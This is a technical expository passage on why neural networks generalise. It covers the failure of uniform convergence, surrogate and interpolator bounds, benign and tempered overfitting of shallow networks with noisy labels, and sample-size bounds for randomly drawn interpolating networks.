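| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 ± 1 |

The classifier gets every training example right and only about 0.004% of new examples wrong. However, it misclassifies every training example whose noise vector we multiply by −1. The proof that the bound is close to 1 uses this fact:

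1. Let S be a random sample and S′ the same sample with all noise vectors reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ has the same distribution as S.
2. Choose any collection of samples with probability at least 1−δ. The probability that S is outside it is at most δ, and the same holds for S′.
3. The probability that the classifier trained on S has a test error above ε is at most δ. The probability that it gets any example in S′ right is also at most δ.
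4. Together these four events have probability at most 4δ, which is below 1 if δ is below 1/4. Some sample S therefore avoids all of them.
5. For this S, the classifier belongs to H and S′ belongs to the collection. The classifier has a test error of at most ε but an error of 1 on S′, so the bound is at least 1−ε.

The definition lets us discard a share δ of the samples, but we must discard the same ones for all classifiers. Each classifier has its own bad sample, so we cannot remove all the bad samples this way. The full theorem requires d to be at least of order N·ln(N/δ) and N·ln(1/ε).

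H can also memorise random labels. Suppose we label a sample at random, reverse the noise of each example whose random label differs from its true one, and train on the result with the true labels. The classifier then almost certainly gives every original example its random label. The Rademacher complexity of H is therefore close to 1, even though almost all its classifiers have tiny test errors.

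A norm bound does no better here. The weight vector has length about 6√N, while the training margins stay near 36. The main term of the margin guarantee for linear classifiers is therefore about 2 for every N, as long as d is much larger than N.

In this example, the classifier's error on S′ is larger than its test error, which is harmless because a guarantee only needs to rule out the opposite case. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they know of no easy way to make the existing techniques one-sided. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples. Their results also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

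The example needs an input dimension much larger than the number of training examples, N. Nagarajan and Kolter give another example in which the dimension only has to grow like ln N. It uses an infinitely wide hidden layer of exponential units, and only the output weights are trained. After one gradient step, each training example x_i contributes y_i·exp(|x + x_i|²/4) to the output at x. If we keep a training example's noise but reverse its signal and label, the largest contribution still comes from the original example, so the network gives the wrong label.

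### Two spheres

For a shallow ReLU network, Nagarajan and Kolter give an experiment, not a proof. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions and lie on two spheres centred at the origin, one per class, with radii 1 and 1.1. The network has 100,000 hidden units and about 100 million parameters. They trained it with SGD on N examples, with N between 4,096 and 65,536, until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as 1/√N.

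The bad sample consists of every training point moved straight to the other sphere, with its label reversed. It has the same distribution as the original sample because the points are uniform on both spheres. The trained network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 examples. Plots show that the network's boundary between the classes bends around each training point and takes in the nearest point on the other sphere. This rarely happens around new points.

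The result depends on the setting. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the new examples and the moved ones perfectly, so the argument gives no lower limit on the bound. The network also gets some of the moved points right unless its width or the input dimension is large enough for the sample size.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple overall but have many tiny distortions near the training data. These distortions hardly affect the test error but could make uniform convergence fail. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, review the evidence on both sides and find it unclear whether uniform convergence explains why practical networks do not overfit. Lei and Xie's bound is slight evidence that it does, since the bound stays below 1 on two real data sets.

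### Bounds for a nearby model

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, propose applying uniform convergence to a different model, the surrogate. For a trained classifier h and a surrogate g, the generalisation gap of h is the sum of three terms:

The test error of h minus its training error equals (test error of h − test error of g) + (test error of g − training error of g) + (training error of g − training error of h).

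Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term, so g can fit the training data slightly worse than h in exchange for a smaller gap.

In one of their examples, inputs are random strings of n bits, and the label indicates whether at most half of the bits are 1. The classifier labels every input correctly except the complements of the training inputs (the same strings with every bit flipped), which it mislabels unless they are also training inputs. It fits the training data and has a test error of at most N/2^n. The complements of a random sample form an equally typical sample, and the classifier almost always mislabels all of it, so uniform convergence fails as before.

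The surrogate discards the first j bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. This does not change the average test error, but the error on the complements falls to about 2^−j. For strings of 100 bits and 10,000 examples, Negrea and colleagues' bound on the gap is 14% if the surrogate discards 20 bits and 0.013% if it discards 30. They warn that the method becomes circular at the extremes. If the surrogate discards everything, it does not depend on the data, and the decomposition only restates the gap.

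The same idea works for the linear classifier with noisy inputs. Setting its noise weights to zero leaves only a few weights, and classical bounds apply to them. The test errors of the two classifiers differ by at most the probability that the noise outweighs the signal, which follows from a direct calculation with Gaussian variables. That calculation is specific to this data distribution. For a network trained on images, one would have to find a surrogate and prove that it predicts new examples about as well as the original.

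Negrea and colleagues also apply the method to linear regression with noisy labels, where the surrogate is the solution for the same data without the noise. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, uniform convergence holds for the surrogate, although it fails for the solution that fits the noise.

### Bounds for interpolators only

Both bad samples work because the classifier is wrong on them. The growth-function bound for consistent classifiers compares test error only for classifiers that make no mistakes on the sample, so it never considers such pairs. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, use the same restriction for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. They prove that with high probability every linear function with weight norm at most B that fits all N examples exactly has

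test error ≤ (1 + η)·B²T/N.

Here the error is the average squared error, T is the average squared length of an input, and η goes to zero as N grows. B must be at least |w*|, the length of the true weight vector.

This bound remains useful when the norm grows with the sample. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the smallest interpolator has a norm of at most about |w*| + σ√(N/T), where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Putting this value in for B gives

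(σ + |w*|√(T/N))².

The N in the denominator cancels the growth of the norm, leaving σ², the error of the best possible predictor, plus terms that vanish if |w*|²T grows more slowly than N. The bound approaches σ² only if the factor in front of B²T/N approaches 1. Earlier results for general data had a large constant and logarithms in place of this factor, so they would allow an error many times larger than σ².

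Peter Bartlett and Philip Long proved in 2020 that a bound on the excess error cannot be tight if it depends only on the learned predictor and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues explain that this does not contradict their result, because such a bound cannot use the fact that the training error is zero. Their proof depends on Gaussian inputs, although they know of no reason why it should not hold more widely. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues extend the approach to other loss functions and to predictors with some training error, but still assume linear predictors and Gaussian data.

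In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the norm bound fails even when it is restricted to interpolators. If we delete the signal weights and keep the noise weights, the output on each training example, multiplied by its label, is about 32, so the classifier still fits the whole sample. Its weight vector is shorter than before, 5.7√N instead of 6√N. But it ignores the signal, so its test error is 50%. A guarantee for all interpolators with at most the norm of the trained classifier therefore cannot be below 50%, while the trained classifier's error is 0.004%.

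### Which algorithms can have tight bounds

These failures don't rule out bounds that use the data and the trained network in some other way. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers formulas that estimate the test error from the training set and the returned classifier alone. It proves that if the class has VC dimension V and there are at most V/2 training examples, every such formula is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for a large share of combinations of algorithm and data source.

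When there are too few examples for any learner to do well on most sources, a generalisation bound must be loose for some combination of algorithm and source. Suppose that a formula C is a valid bound for every source that some classifier in the class labels perfectly. Consider the learner that returns the classifier with the smallest C among those that fit the sample. The true rule also fits the sample, so the learner's test error is at most C for the true rule. Because no learner does well on most sources, C must be large for the true rule on many of them. The bound is then very loose for an algorithm that returns the true rule, because its test error is zero.

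Gastpar and colleagues argue that this result covers norm bounds, including those based on the path norm, but they acknowledge that others disagree. The result does not cover bounds that also depend on the training algorithm. For example, if an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same classifier, the training error is an excellent estimate of the test error.

When an algorithm learns certain rules well, its test error can be impossible to estimate accurately from the sample, even if we know the algorithm. A parity function outputs 1 if the number of 1s in a fixed subset of the input bits is odd, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a random parity function labels n random inputs of n bits, and an algorithm always returns a parity function that fits the data. With a probability of about 58%, exactly two parity functions fit. One is the true rule and the other is wrong on half of all inputs,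 but the sample does not show which is which. The test error is therefore either 0 or 50%, and any estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases. Gastpar and colleagues prove more generally that if an algorithm learns a suitable subset of the parity functions, no formula can estimate its test error to within 25 percentage points on all data distributions.

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound for any algorithm that prefers the members of a certain set of functions whenever one of them fits the data. If the VC dimension V is sufficiently large and there are at most √V/10 examples, there is such a set, along with a family of data distributions, for which every estimate of the algorithm's error is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 1/6. The case of between √V and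 V examples is still open.

Gastpar and colleagues also prove that tight bounds exist for algorithms whose loss changes little when we remove several training examples. The linear classifier with noisy inputs is stable by some definitions but not by others. Replacing one of its 1,000 training examples changes its output on a typical new input by about 0.05, compared with a signal of 4. But uniform stability also considers the worst input, such as the replaced example with its noise reversed. On that input, the replacement changes the classifier's output, multiplied by the label, from about −28 to about 4, so the algorithm is completely unstable by that measure.

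Proving that a tight bound exists does not give a way to calculate it. According to *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), computing uniform stability exactly is usually infeasible for deep networks. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) adds that the usual substitutes, which track changes in the parameters, can give vacuous bounds for interpolating models. The positive result also assumes a given family of sources, so it requires some prior knowledge of the data.

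### Bounds that depend on the data

Two recent papers avoid the VC dimension by making such assumptions explicit. *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds a network's test error using the distance between the test and training sets. If a network fits a training example exactly, its output on a test input differs from that example's label by at most the distance between the two inputs after the first layer's weights are applied, times the largest slope of the remaining layers. Adding the difference between the two labels bounds the error on the test example. The full bound averages the square of this sum over the test set, using the training example that gives the smallest sum for each test example.

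For networks whose layers never get wider, Bapu and colleagues construct an exact fit whose largest slope is 1 at any depth. The construction requires no more training examples than input dimensions, which means at most 784 for MNIST. The first layer solves a linear regression and the later layers pass the result on unchanged, so extra parameters don't change the function and therefore don't change the bound. On MNIST, the bound was within 22% of the true test error on average. However, computing it requires the test labels, which are enough to measure the test error directly.

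The bound in Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, applies to shallow networks whose parameters all lie between −1 and 1. It assumes that a network with k₀ hidden units can classify every possible input from the source correctly with a margin of at least c. A network of any width k > k₀ that minimises the training loss on N examples then has, with high probability, a test error of at most order

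k₀/(ck) + d(k₀ + c)√(ln(4d))/(c√N) + 1/√N.

The path norm explains why the bound decreases as the width k grows. With all parameters at most 1 in size, the path norm grows at most in proportion to k. A wide network can also contain about k/k₀ copies of the small network of width k₀, which increases the margin at the same rate. A network that minimises the training loss must do at least as well as these copies, so the ratio of path norm to margin depends on k₀ and not on k.

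Limiting the parameters to this range is a form of explicit regularisation, which Nagarajan and Kolter's argument does not exclude. The assumption about the source rules out noisy labels, and the bound needs impractically many examples. With 784 inputs, k₀ = 10 and c = 1, reducing the middle term to 10% takes about 60 billion examples, ignoring the unspecified constant. Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some sources that require k₀ hidden units, every network that minimises the training loss generalises poorly if the number of examples is below a constant times k₀.

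## Shallow networks that fit noisy labels exactly

Real data contain mistakes, and a network that fits its training set perfectly also fits the mistakes. Suppose that a true rule labels every input + or −, and that noise then flips each label independently with probability p < ½, in the training data and in new data alike. The clean error e of a classifier is the probability that it disagrees with the true rule on a new input. Its error on new noisy labels is

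p(1−e) + (1−p)e = p + (1−2p)e ≥ p.

An interpolator has zero training error, so its generalisation gap is at least the noise rate p. Any correct bound that covers interpolators must therefore be at least p, even if they have learned the true rule. If the noisy error is at most B, the clean error is at most (B−p)/(1−2p). With 20% noise, a bound of 35% on the noisy error guarantees a clean error of at most 25%.

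If each of N labels is flipped with probability p, there are about 2^(N·H(p)) typical patterns of flips, where H(p) is the entropy in bits. A class that can fit the noisy labels at least half the time must produce about that many labellings, so the growth-function bound on the error of a consistent classifier is at least about 2H(p). This is 16% for 1% noise and 94% for 10% noise, and the bound is vacuous above 11% noise.

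### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify interpolating methods by their error as the sample grows. Overfitting is benign if the clean error goes to 0, catastrophic if it goes to ½, the error of random guessing, and tempered if it settles in between. For real-valued labels, the excess error over the best possible predictor goes to 0 in the benign case, to a positive finite value in the tempered case and to infinity in the catastrophic case.

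The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is a simple case of tempered overfitting. In a large sample, the closest example almost always has the same true label as the new input, but noise has flipped the recorded label with probability p. The classifier's error is therefore p on clean labels and 2p(1−p) on noisy labels. Mallinar and colleagues report that deep networks used in practice also overfit in a tempered way.

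### The least-norm network on a line

Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, study inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1] with noisy real-valued labels. Their learner considers all shallow ReLU networks, of any width, that fit every example exactly, and returns the one with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Each network also has a linear term a₀x + b₀, and the sum excludes its coefficients.

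A unit aσ(wx + b) bends the output at τ = −b/w and changes its slope by |aw|. After rescaling, its contribution to the sum of squares is 2|a|√(w² + b²), or

2|aw|√(1 + τ²).

The learner therefore minimises the total change of slope, with bends far from zero costing slightly more.

Joining the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0) with straight lines takes two bends, at x = 1 and x = 2, which each change the slope by 1. Leaving out a common factor of 2, these bends contribute √2 + √5, or 3.65, to the squared norm. Extending the two outer lines until they meet at (1.5, 1.5) also fits the points, with one bend that changes the slope by 2 and contributes 2√3.25, or 3.61. The least-norm network therefore has the single bend, and its peak is 50% above the highest data point.

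In general, the network follows the straight line between two neighbouring data points unless the connect-the-dots line through the data bends the same way at both. In that case, the network may form a spike inside the triangle between that straight line and the extensions of the segments on either side. It must form a spike if the connect-the-dots line bends one way at exactly two consecutive points and the other way at the points just before and after them. Random noise regularly produces this pattern.

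The height of a spike depends on the spacing of the points. Let ℓ₁ be the gap under the spike and ℓ₀ and ℓ₂ the gaps on either side. Noise makes neighbouring labels differ by a constant amount, so the outer lines have slopes of about 1/ℓ₀ and 1/ℓ₂. The gentler slope limits the spike's height, which is about ℓ₁/max(ℓ₀, ℓ₂).

If we measure the error by its q-th power, the spike contributes about

ℓ₁^(q+1)/max(ℓ₀, ℓ₂)^q.

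The gaps between N random points behave like independent exponential variables with mean 1, divided by N. If M is the larger of two such variables, the probability that M is below a small t is about t², because both must be below t. The average of 1/M is 2 ln 2, about 1.39, and the average of 1/M² is infinite.

For absolute error (q = 1), the spikes therefore add only a constant multiple of the noise level, and overfitting is tempered. For squared error (q = 2), a few very tall spikes dominate. Joshi and colleagues prove that the error then goes to infinity as N grows, though by the rough calculation above it grows only like log N. For q between 1 and 2, the error is at most a constant times 1/(2−q) times the noise level, and for Gaussian noise it is of this order.

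The result also depends on whether we average the error over training sets. To the left of the second training point, the network follows the line through the first two points, which can be very steep if those points are extremely close together. As a result, even the absolute error is infinite when averaged over training sets, although it is moderate for almost every training set.

Catastrophic overfitting requires both noise and uneven spacing. If the points lie on an even grid, a spike can at most double the height of the function, and overfitting is tempered for every q. The line that joins neighbouring points is also tempered for every q on random points, because its value always lies between two neighbouring labels. This line is a shallow ReLU network too, and it has the same norm as the spiky network if the biases don't count towards the norm.

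A norm bound does not distinguish these cases. A network that exactly fits N noisy points on [0, 1] has about N bends with slope changes of order N, so its path norm is at least of order N². A bound proportional to the path norm divided by √N therefore grows with N, even where the error is tempered.

### Classification and the input dimension

Classification depends only on the sign of the output, so the height of a spike does not matter. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, consider the simplest case, in which every true label is + and noise flips a fraction p of them. They train shallow ReLU networks with a loss such as the logistic loss. Once a network fits all the data, gradient descent with tiny steps moves the direction of its weights towards a stationary point of the problem of minimising the weight norm subject to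 a margin of at least 1 on every example.

For inputs on a line and large samples, every stationary point has a clean error between c·p⁵ and C√p at any width, where the constants c and C do not depend on N. The upper limit comes from uniform convergence. The labels change about 2p(1−p)N times along the line, so order pN units can fit them, and the class of stationary networks has a VC dimension of the same order. The usual square-root bound then gives √(pN/N) = √p. The bound for consistent classifiers would improve this to order p·log(1/p). Uniform convergence can give a useful guarantee here when p is small, because only the noise makes the VC dimension grow with N.

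If the network is also a local minimum of the norm problem, its clean error is proportional to p. Next to an isolated point labelled −1, the network runs in a straight line from −1 to +1, so it is wrong on about half of the gap between that point and its neighbour. Between two points labelled +1, it stays positive. A network that was straight between all neighbouring points would predict the same labels as the nearest-neighbour classifier, with a clean error of exactly p in the limit.

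In high dimensions, the clean error can instead be close to 0. Kornowski and colleagues prove this for N random points on a sphere in d dimensions when p is below some constant, d is at least of order N², up to logarithms, and the weight norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The inputs are then almost orthogonal, so the network can correct one example without affecting the others. The solution with the smallest norm uses the biases to output + everywhere and adds a correction for each − example. Its squared norm is proportional to the number of − examples. Without large biases, the squared norm needed to fit the data is proportional to the much larger number of + examples. A new input is almost orthogonal to all the weight vectors, so the biases determine its predicted label.

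This argument fails without biases. A network with two hidden units and no biases can fit a − example only if at least one output weight is negative. Its output is then zero or less wherever the other unit is off, which is half of the sphere. The clean error is therefore at least 50% if the network fits even one − label.

Kornowski and colleagues also trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 500 and 2,000 examples. As d increased relative to N, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign, although the clean error remained well above zero for p close to ½, even in the highest dimension. Networks with 50 and 3,000 units gave almost the same results.

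*Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) reduces the required dimension from order N² log N to order N. For 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, the dimension falls from about seven million to 1,000. A leaky ReLU is max(t, αt) with a small positive α, so its slope is never zero. Each input has a signal part ±√γ·v, whose sign gives the true label, and a random part of squared length about 1−γ in the directions perpendicular to v.

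Whether overfitting is benign depends on γ. A linear classifier can give the signal direction the weight 1/√γ and then correct the pN flipped examples along their own random parts. The squared length of its weight vector is of order 1/γ + pN. A classifier that ignores the signal and fits all examples through their random parts has squared length of order N. If γ is at least of order 1/(pN), the first classifier's squared length is much smaller when p is small. On a new input, its corrections add only a random term of size about √(pN/d), compared with a signal of about 1. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches a network whose norm is within a constant factor of that of the best linear classifier, which is enough for benign overfitting. If γ is below order 1/d, the clean error is at least 1/8.

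In these high-dimensional results, d is at least N, so the growth-function bound is vacuous even for a single threshold neuron. The trained network can still have a clean error close to zero.

### Benign overfitting in a fixed dimension

When N grows and the dimension stays fixed, the training points crowd together, and a smooth interpolator cannot confine its corrections for noisy labels to tiny regions. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* for interpolators that are nearly as smooth as possible, as measured by a Sobolev norm, which accounts for the size of a function and its derivatives. In three dimensions, for example, the result covers the norm that uses squared derivatives up to second order.

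The proof starts with a function that fits all the labels by giving each training point its own bump, about as wide as the typical gap between points, N^(−1/d). The smoothest interpolator has at most this function's norm. Much narrower bumps have larger norms, so the interpolator can have them at only a small share of the points. Around a fixed share of the noisy points, it is therefore wrong on a region with a volume of order 1/N. These regions add up to a constant error, however large N is.

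A shallow ReLU network can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well if most of its hidden units start out localised. In *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025) study this for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. Before training, a small share of the hidden units have ordinary Gaussian weights, and each of the others is active only on a tiny cap of the sphere around a random centre. Gradient flow then produces a smooth function close to the solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large functions, plus a narrow spike at each training point that fits the remaining noise.

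The caps shrink so fast that the spikes together cover a vanishing share of the sphere. With 1,000 examples in three dimensions, they cover about 0.001% of it under one of the shrinking schedules. The training error goes to zero, and the test error approaches that of the best possible predictor.

In three dimensions, the proof requires a width of order N¹⁰, up to logarithmic factors, under a schedule that makes both errors fall like 1/√N for suitable targets. By contrast, the nested half-spaces from an earlier section fit any real labels on 1,000 three-dimensional points in general position with 500 units. In a simulation of the infinite-width limit, with noise variance σ², the excess error fell from 0.143σ² at 250 examples to 0.0055σ² at 4,000. It is not known whether training from ordinary initial weights can produce such localised units.

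Even when overfitting is benign, fitting the noise may not help. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) cites two 2025 analyses of shallow networks in which fitting the noisy labels eventually raises the test error, so stopping training earlier is better. In image experiments, large convolutional and residual networks showed essentially no such deterioration and reached their best test performance with the noisy labels memorised.

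### The smallest network that fits

A learner can also choose the interpolator with the fewest weights. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, analyse this rule for threshold networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. These networks have a fixed depth of at least 16, so they are not shallow. The inputs are strings of d bits, a teacher network of fixed size supplies the true labels, and noise corrupts a fraction p of them. The sample size N must be much larger than d² log d, but small enough that inputs rarely repeat, because no network can fit two copies of an input with different labels.

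The theorem shows that if the label flips are independent of the inputs, the expected error on noisy labels tends to 2p(1−p), the same as for the nearest-neighbour classifier, so the clean error tends to p. If the noise may depend on the inputs, the limit of the expected error on noisy labels is at most 1 − 2^(−H(p)).

| Noise p | Independent noise: error tends to | Any noise: error at most | Extra weights per example, H(p) |
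|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 32.0% | 39.4% | 0.72 |

The last column follows from an explicit network. One part copies the teacher, another records which training labels are wrong, and two final layers reverse the teacher's answer on those examples. There are about 2^(N·H(p)) ways to choose pN wrong labels out of N, so the record needs about N·H(p) bits. Harel and colleagues build one with that many binary weights, plus lower-order terms. They use a generator that expands a short seed into a long table, and some seed gives the right entry for every training input. The digit-packing networks described earlier would be far too large because they also store the positions of all the points.

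The network needs a fixed number of weights to represent the rule, plus a number that grows with N to fit the noise. Random labels (p = ½) must be memorised entirely, which takes about one binary weight per example. With 10% noise, fitting the noise takes 47% as many.

Harel and colleagues prove the theorem with information theory, but the counting argument for neurons with ±1 weights gives the same limits here. There are about 2^(N·H(p)) candidate networks of this size, to leading order, so the expected number that fit the data despite an error of at least E on noisy labels is at most

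2^(N·H(p))·(1−E)^N,

which goes to zero if E is above 1 − 2^(−H(p)). This is a uniform bound over all interpolators in the class, and it is informative because the class is only just large enough to fit the noise.

For independent noise we can count more precisely. A network with clean error e fits the data only if it disagrees with the teacher on exactly the flipped examples. When pN labels are wrong, the probability of this is about 2^(−N(H(p)+D)), where

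D = p·log₂(p/e) + (1−p)·log₂((1−p)/(1−e)).

D is zero when e = p and positive otherwise. Multiplying by the number of candidates leaves 2^(−N·D), so for large N only networks with a clean error close to p remain. The lower-order terms are as large as N^(3/4) times a power of log N, so this may require a very large sample.

By the same calculation, a lower clean error requires more weights. A class must contain at least 2^(N(H(p)+D)) networks before one with clean error e is likely to fit the noisy labels. With 10% noise, a clean error of 1% requires at least 0.68 binary weights per example instead of 0.47, and a clean error of 0.1% requires about 1.0. The smallest network that fits the labels has too few weights to confine its exceptions to the training points.

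The guarantee weakens with finer weights because each weight can take more values. Harel and colleagues give a limit of about 1 − Q^(−H(p)) when each weight has Q possible values. For 8-bit weights and 1% noise, this limit is 36%.

### Paying for noise with width

The slab construction shows how many extra hidden units a shallow threshold network with real weights can use to fit noisy labels. Suppose there are 100 inputs and 100,000 examples in general position, the true rule is a hyperplane, and 500 positive and 500 negative labels are wrong. One hidden unit computes the rule. Ten slabs, each made of two units and containing 100 wrongly labelled points, reverse the rule's answer on those points. This takes 21 hidden units, while Baum's construction needs 1,000 for arbitrary labels on the same points.

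A single neuron that fitted 100,000 clean examples would have a growth-function bound of 2.5% on its error. For the network with 21 units the bound is 53%, which is worse than guessing. Yet by making the slabs thin enough, we can bring this network's clean error as close to zero as we like, and its error on noisy labels as close as we like to the minimum of 1%. Other networks with 21 units fit the same data with wider slabs and have higher error.

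Depth can replace width in this construction. Madhow and Wang (*Deep lifts*, 2026) store a few of the wrong labels in each layer, so a ReLU network of fixed width can fit them if its depth grows in proportion to N. They prove that, for suitable N, a randomly chosen interpolating network of this shape has clean error at most on the order of the width times the noise rate, up to logarithmic factors.

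## Interpolating networks drawn at random

The simplest way to find an interpolating network is guess and check. The learner draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution, checks whether the network fits every training example, and starts again if it does not. The learner accepts any network that fits. For a single neuron, this procedure is the Gibbs learner. Guess and check can also generalise with networks large enough to memorise their data, if some small network computes the true labels.

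### Why one probability sets the sample size

Let p* be the probability that a randomly drawn network agrees with the true function on all inputs. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that the number of examples needed to generalise grows with ln(1/p*). A short proof compares the share of draws that agree with the true function everywhere to the share that fit the examples but have high error.

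1. The probability that the learner returns a network with test error above ε is the share of draws that fit the data and have such an error, divided by the share of draws that fit the data.
2. The second share is at least p* for every sample, because a network that agrees with the true function always fits.
3. A fixed network with error above ε fits N independent examples with probability at most (1−ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Averaged over samples, the first share is therefore at most e^(−εN).

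The probability of a test error above ε is then at most e^(−εN)/p*, and this is at most δ if

N ≥ (ln(1/p*) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Buzaglo and colleagues have 3 ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ) because their proof is based on the number of guesses. The true function usually appears within about 1/p* guesses, all of which the learner could have drawn before seeing the data. The learner therefore chooses from a list of about 1/p* functions, and by the standard bound for a finite class, on the order of ln(1/p*) examples are enough.

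This argument does not use the VC dimension. A uniform bound has to cover interpolators that are wrong on almost every new input, but here they count only in proportion to how often a random draw produces them. By the same calculation, the average share of interpolators with error above ε is at most e^(−εN)/p*, which falls exponentially with N.

The result is useful only if p* is not too small. If every function in a class had exactly one setting of the weights, all functions would be equally likely and ln(1/p*) would be the logarithm of the size of the class. Buzaglo and colleagues use a programming example to show how redundancy changes this. Suppose programs are strings of exactly C bits and the computer ignores everything after the first END marker. A program that takes t bits, including the marker, can be followed by any C−t bits. A random string therefore computes the same function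 as that program with probability at least 2^−t, however large C is.

### A narrow teacher inside a wide student

Neural networks have a similar redundancy. Let the teacher be a shallow network with k* hidden units that computes the true labels, and let the student be a shallow network with k > k* units. Every weight and bias takes one of Q values, including 0, and the learner draws each of them uniformly. The student computes the same function as the teacher if

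- k* of its hidden units have the teacher's input weights, biases and output weights,
- its output bias is the teacher's, and
- the other k−k* units have output weight 0.

The input weights and biases of the other units can then take any values. The conditions fix k*(d+1) + k + 1 weights, so

ln(1/p*) ≤ (k*(d+1) + k + 1)·ln Q.

Suppose the teacher has 5 hidden units, the student has 100, there are 100 inputs and each weight has 8 bits, so Q = 256. The student has 10,201 parameters. The conditions fix 606 of them, which are the teacher's 511 plus one output weight for each of the 95 surplus units, and leave the other 9,595 free. With the formula of Buzaglo and colleagues, ln(1/p*) is at most 3,360, and about 34,000 examples guarantee a test error of at most 10% with 95% confidence.

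The growth-function bound for 100 ReLUs with real weights needs about six million examples for the same guarantee. Part of the difference comes from the 8-bit weights. There are 256^10,201 students with 8-bit weights, and a bound that covers all of them at once needs 566,000 examples. The remaining factor of 17 comes from drawing the network at random.

The five teacher units can also occupy any five places in the student's hidden layer, in any order. This makes p* about nine billion times larger, but it reduces the number of examples needed by only about 230, because that number depends on the logarithm of p*.

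The table gives the number of examples that guarantee an error of at most 10% for wider students, with the same teacher.

| Student's hidden units | Parameters | Random interpolator | Every interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 511 | 28,400 | 28,400 |
| 100 | 10,201 | 33,700 | 566,000 |
| 1,000 | 102,001 | 83,600 | 5.7 million |
| 10,000 | 1,020,001 | 583,000 | 57 million |

Each surplus unit adds 102 parameters but raises the number of examples needed by only about 55. With 1,000 or more units, the guarantee for a random interpolator therefore holds with fewer examples than parameters. The theorem covers every activation that is zero at zero, including the threshold. A threshold network with 1,000 units and real weights can fit every labelling of 100,001 points in general position, which is more than the 83,600 examples in the table.

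The student's width still matters. A learner that always returned the narrowest network that fits the data would need only about 28,400 examples at any student width, but such a network is hard to find.

Extra width gives the student more values to match in deeper networks, because the units that copy the teacher must have zero weights from every surplus unit in the layer below. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this number by giving each hidden unit its own scaling factor, as common normalisation methods do. A unit whose scale and bias are both zero outputs zero, so the weights leading out of it can take any value. The scaling factors do not help in the shallow example, where they raise the number of values the student must match from 606 to 707.

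### Continuous weights

If the weights are real numbers, a random draw almost never gives an output weight of exactly zero, so p* is zero. The argument then has to count networks that behave almost like the teacher.

Buzaglo and colleagues do this for shallow networks with leaky ReLUs and no biases. They assume that no training input lies within an angle α of any teacher hyperplane. A random direction falls within α of a given one with probability about (sin α)^d, so k* units add k*·d·ln(1/sin α) to the sample size. The output weights add a similar term proportional to k. For Gaussian inputs, Buzaglo and colleagues found margins close to the limit of numerical precision, and the bound was no better than the one for weights with finitely many values.

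Madhow and Wang treat ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly from an interval. A network fits an example if its output is within a small tolerance τ of the label, and its error is the probability that it misses by more than τ on a new input. Let the student have width k and depth L, and the teacher width k* and depth L*. (Madhow and Wang write W and D for the student's width and depth, w and d for the teacher's, and n for N.) With high probability, the student's error is at most of order

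k*·L*·k·L/N,

up to logarithms and a factor proportional to the number of inputs.

The proof uses the same ratio of shares, with volumes in place of counts. In every layer, k* of the student's units copy the teacher, and each weight can vary slightly. The other units have strongly negative biases and very small weights from the copying units, so they are always off and their outgoing weights are unrestricted. For a student with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, a teacher of width 5 and 100 inputs, this restricts about 155,000 of 9.1 million parameters. The factor L* appears because a small change in a weight can grow exponentially as it passes through the teacher's layers. The allowed range for each weight must then shrink exponentially with the teacher's depth, so the magnitude of its logarithm grows in proportion to L*.

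For one hidden layer the rate becomes k*·k/N, but this hides a factor of d that makes it no better than counting all of the student's parameters. This is because the surplus units are switched off by their input weights, which make up most of a shallow network's weights.

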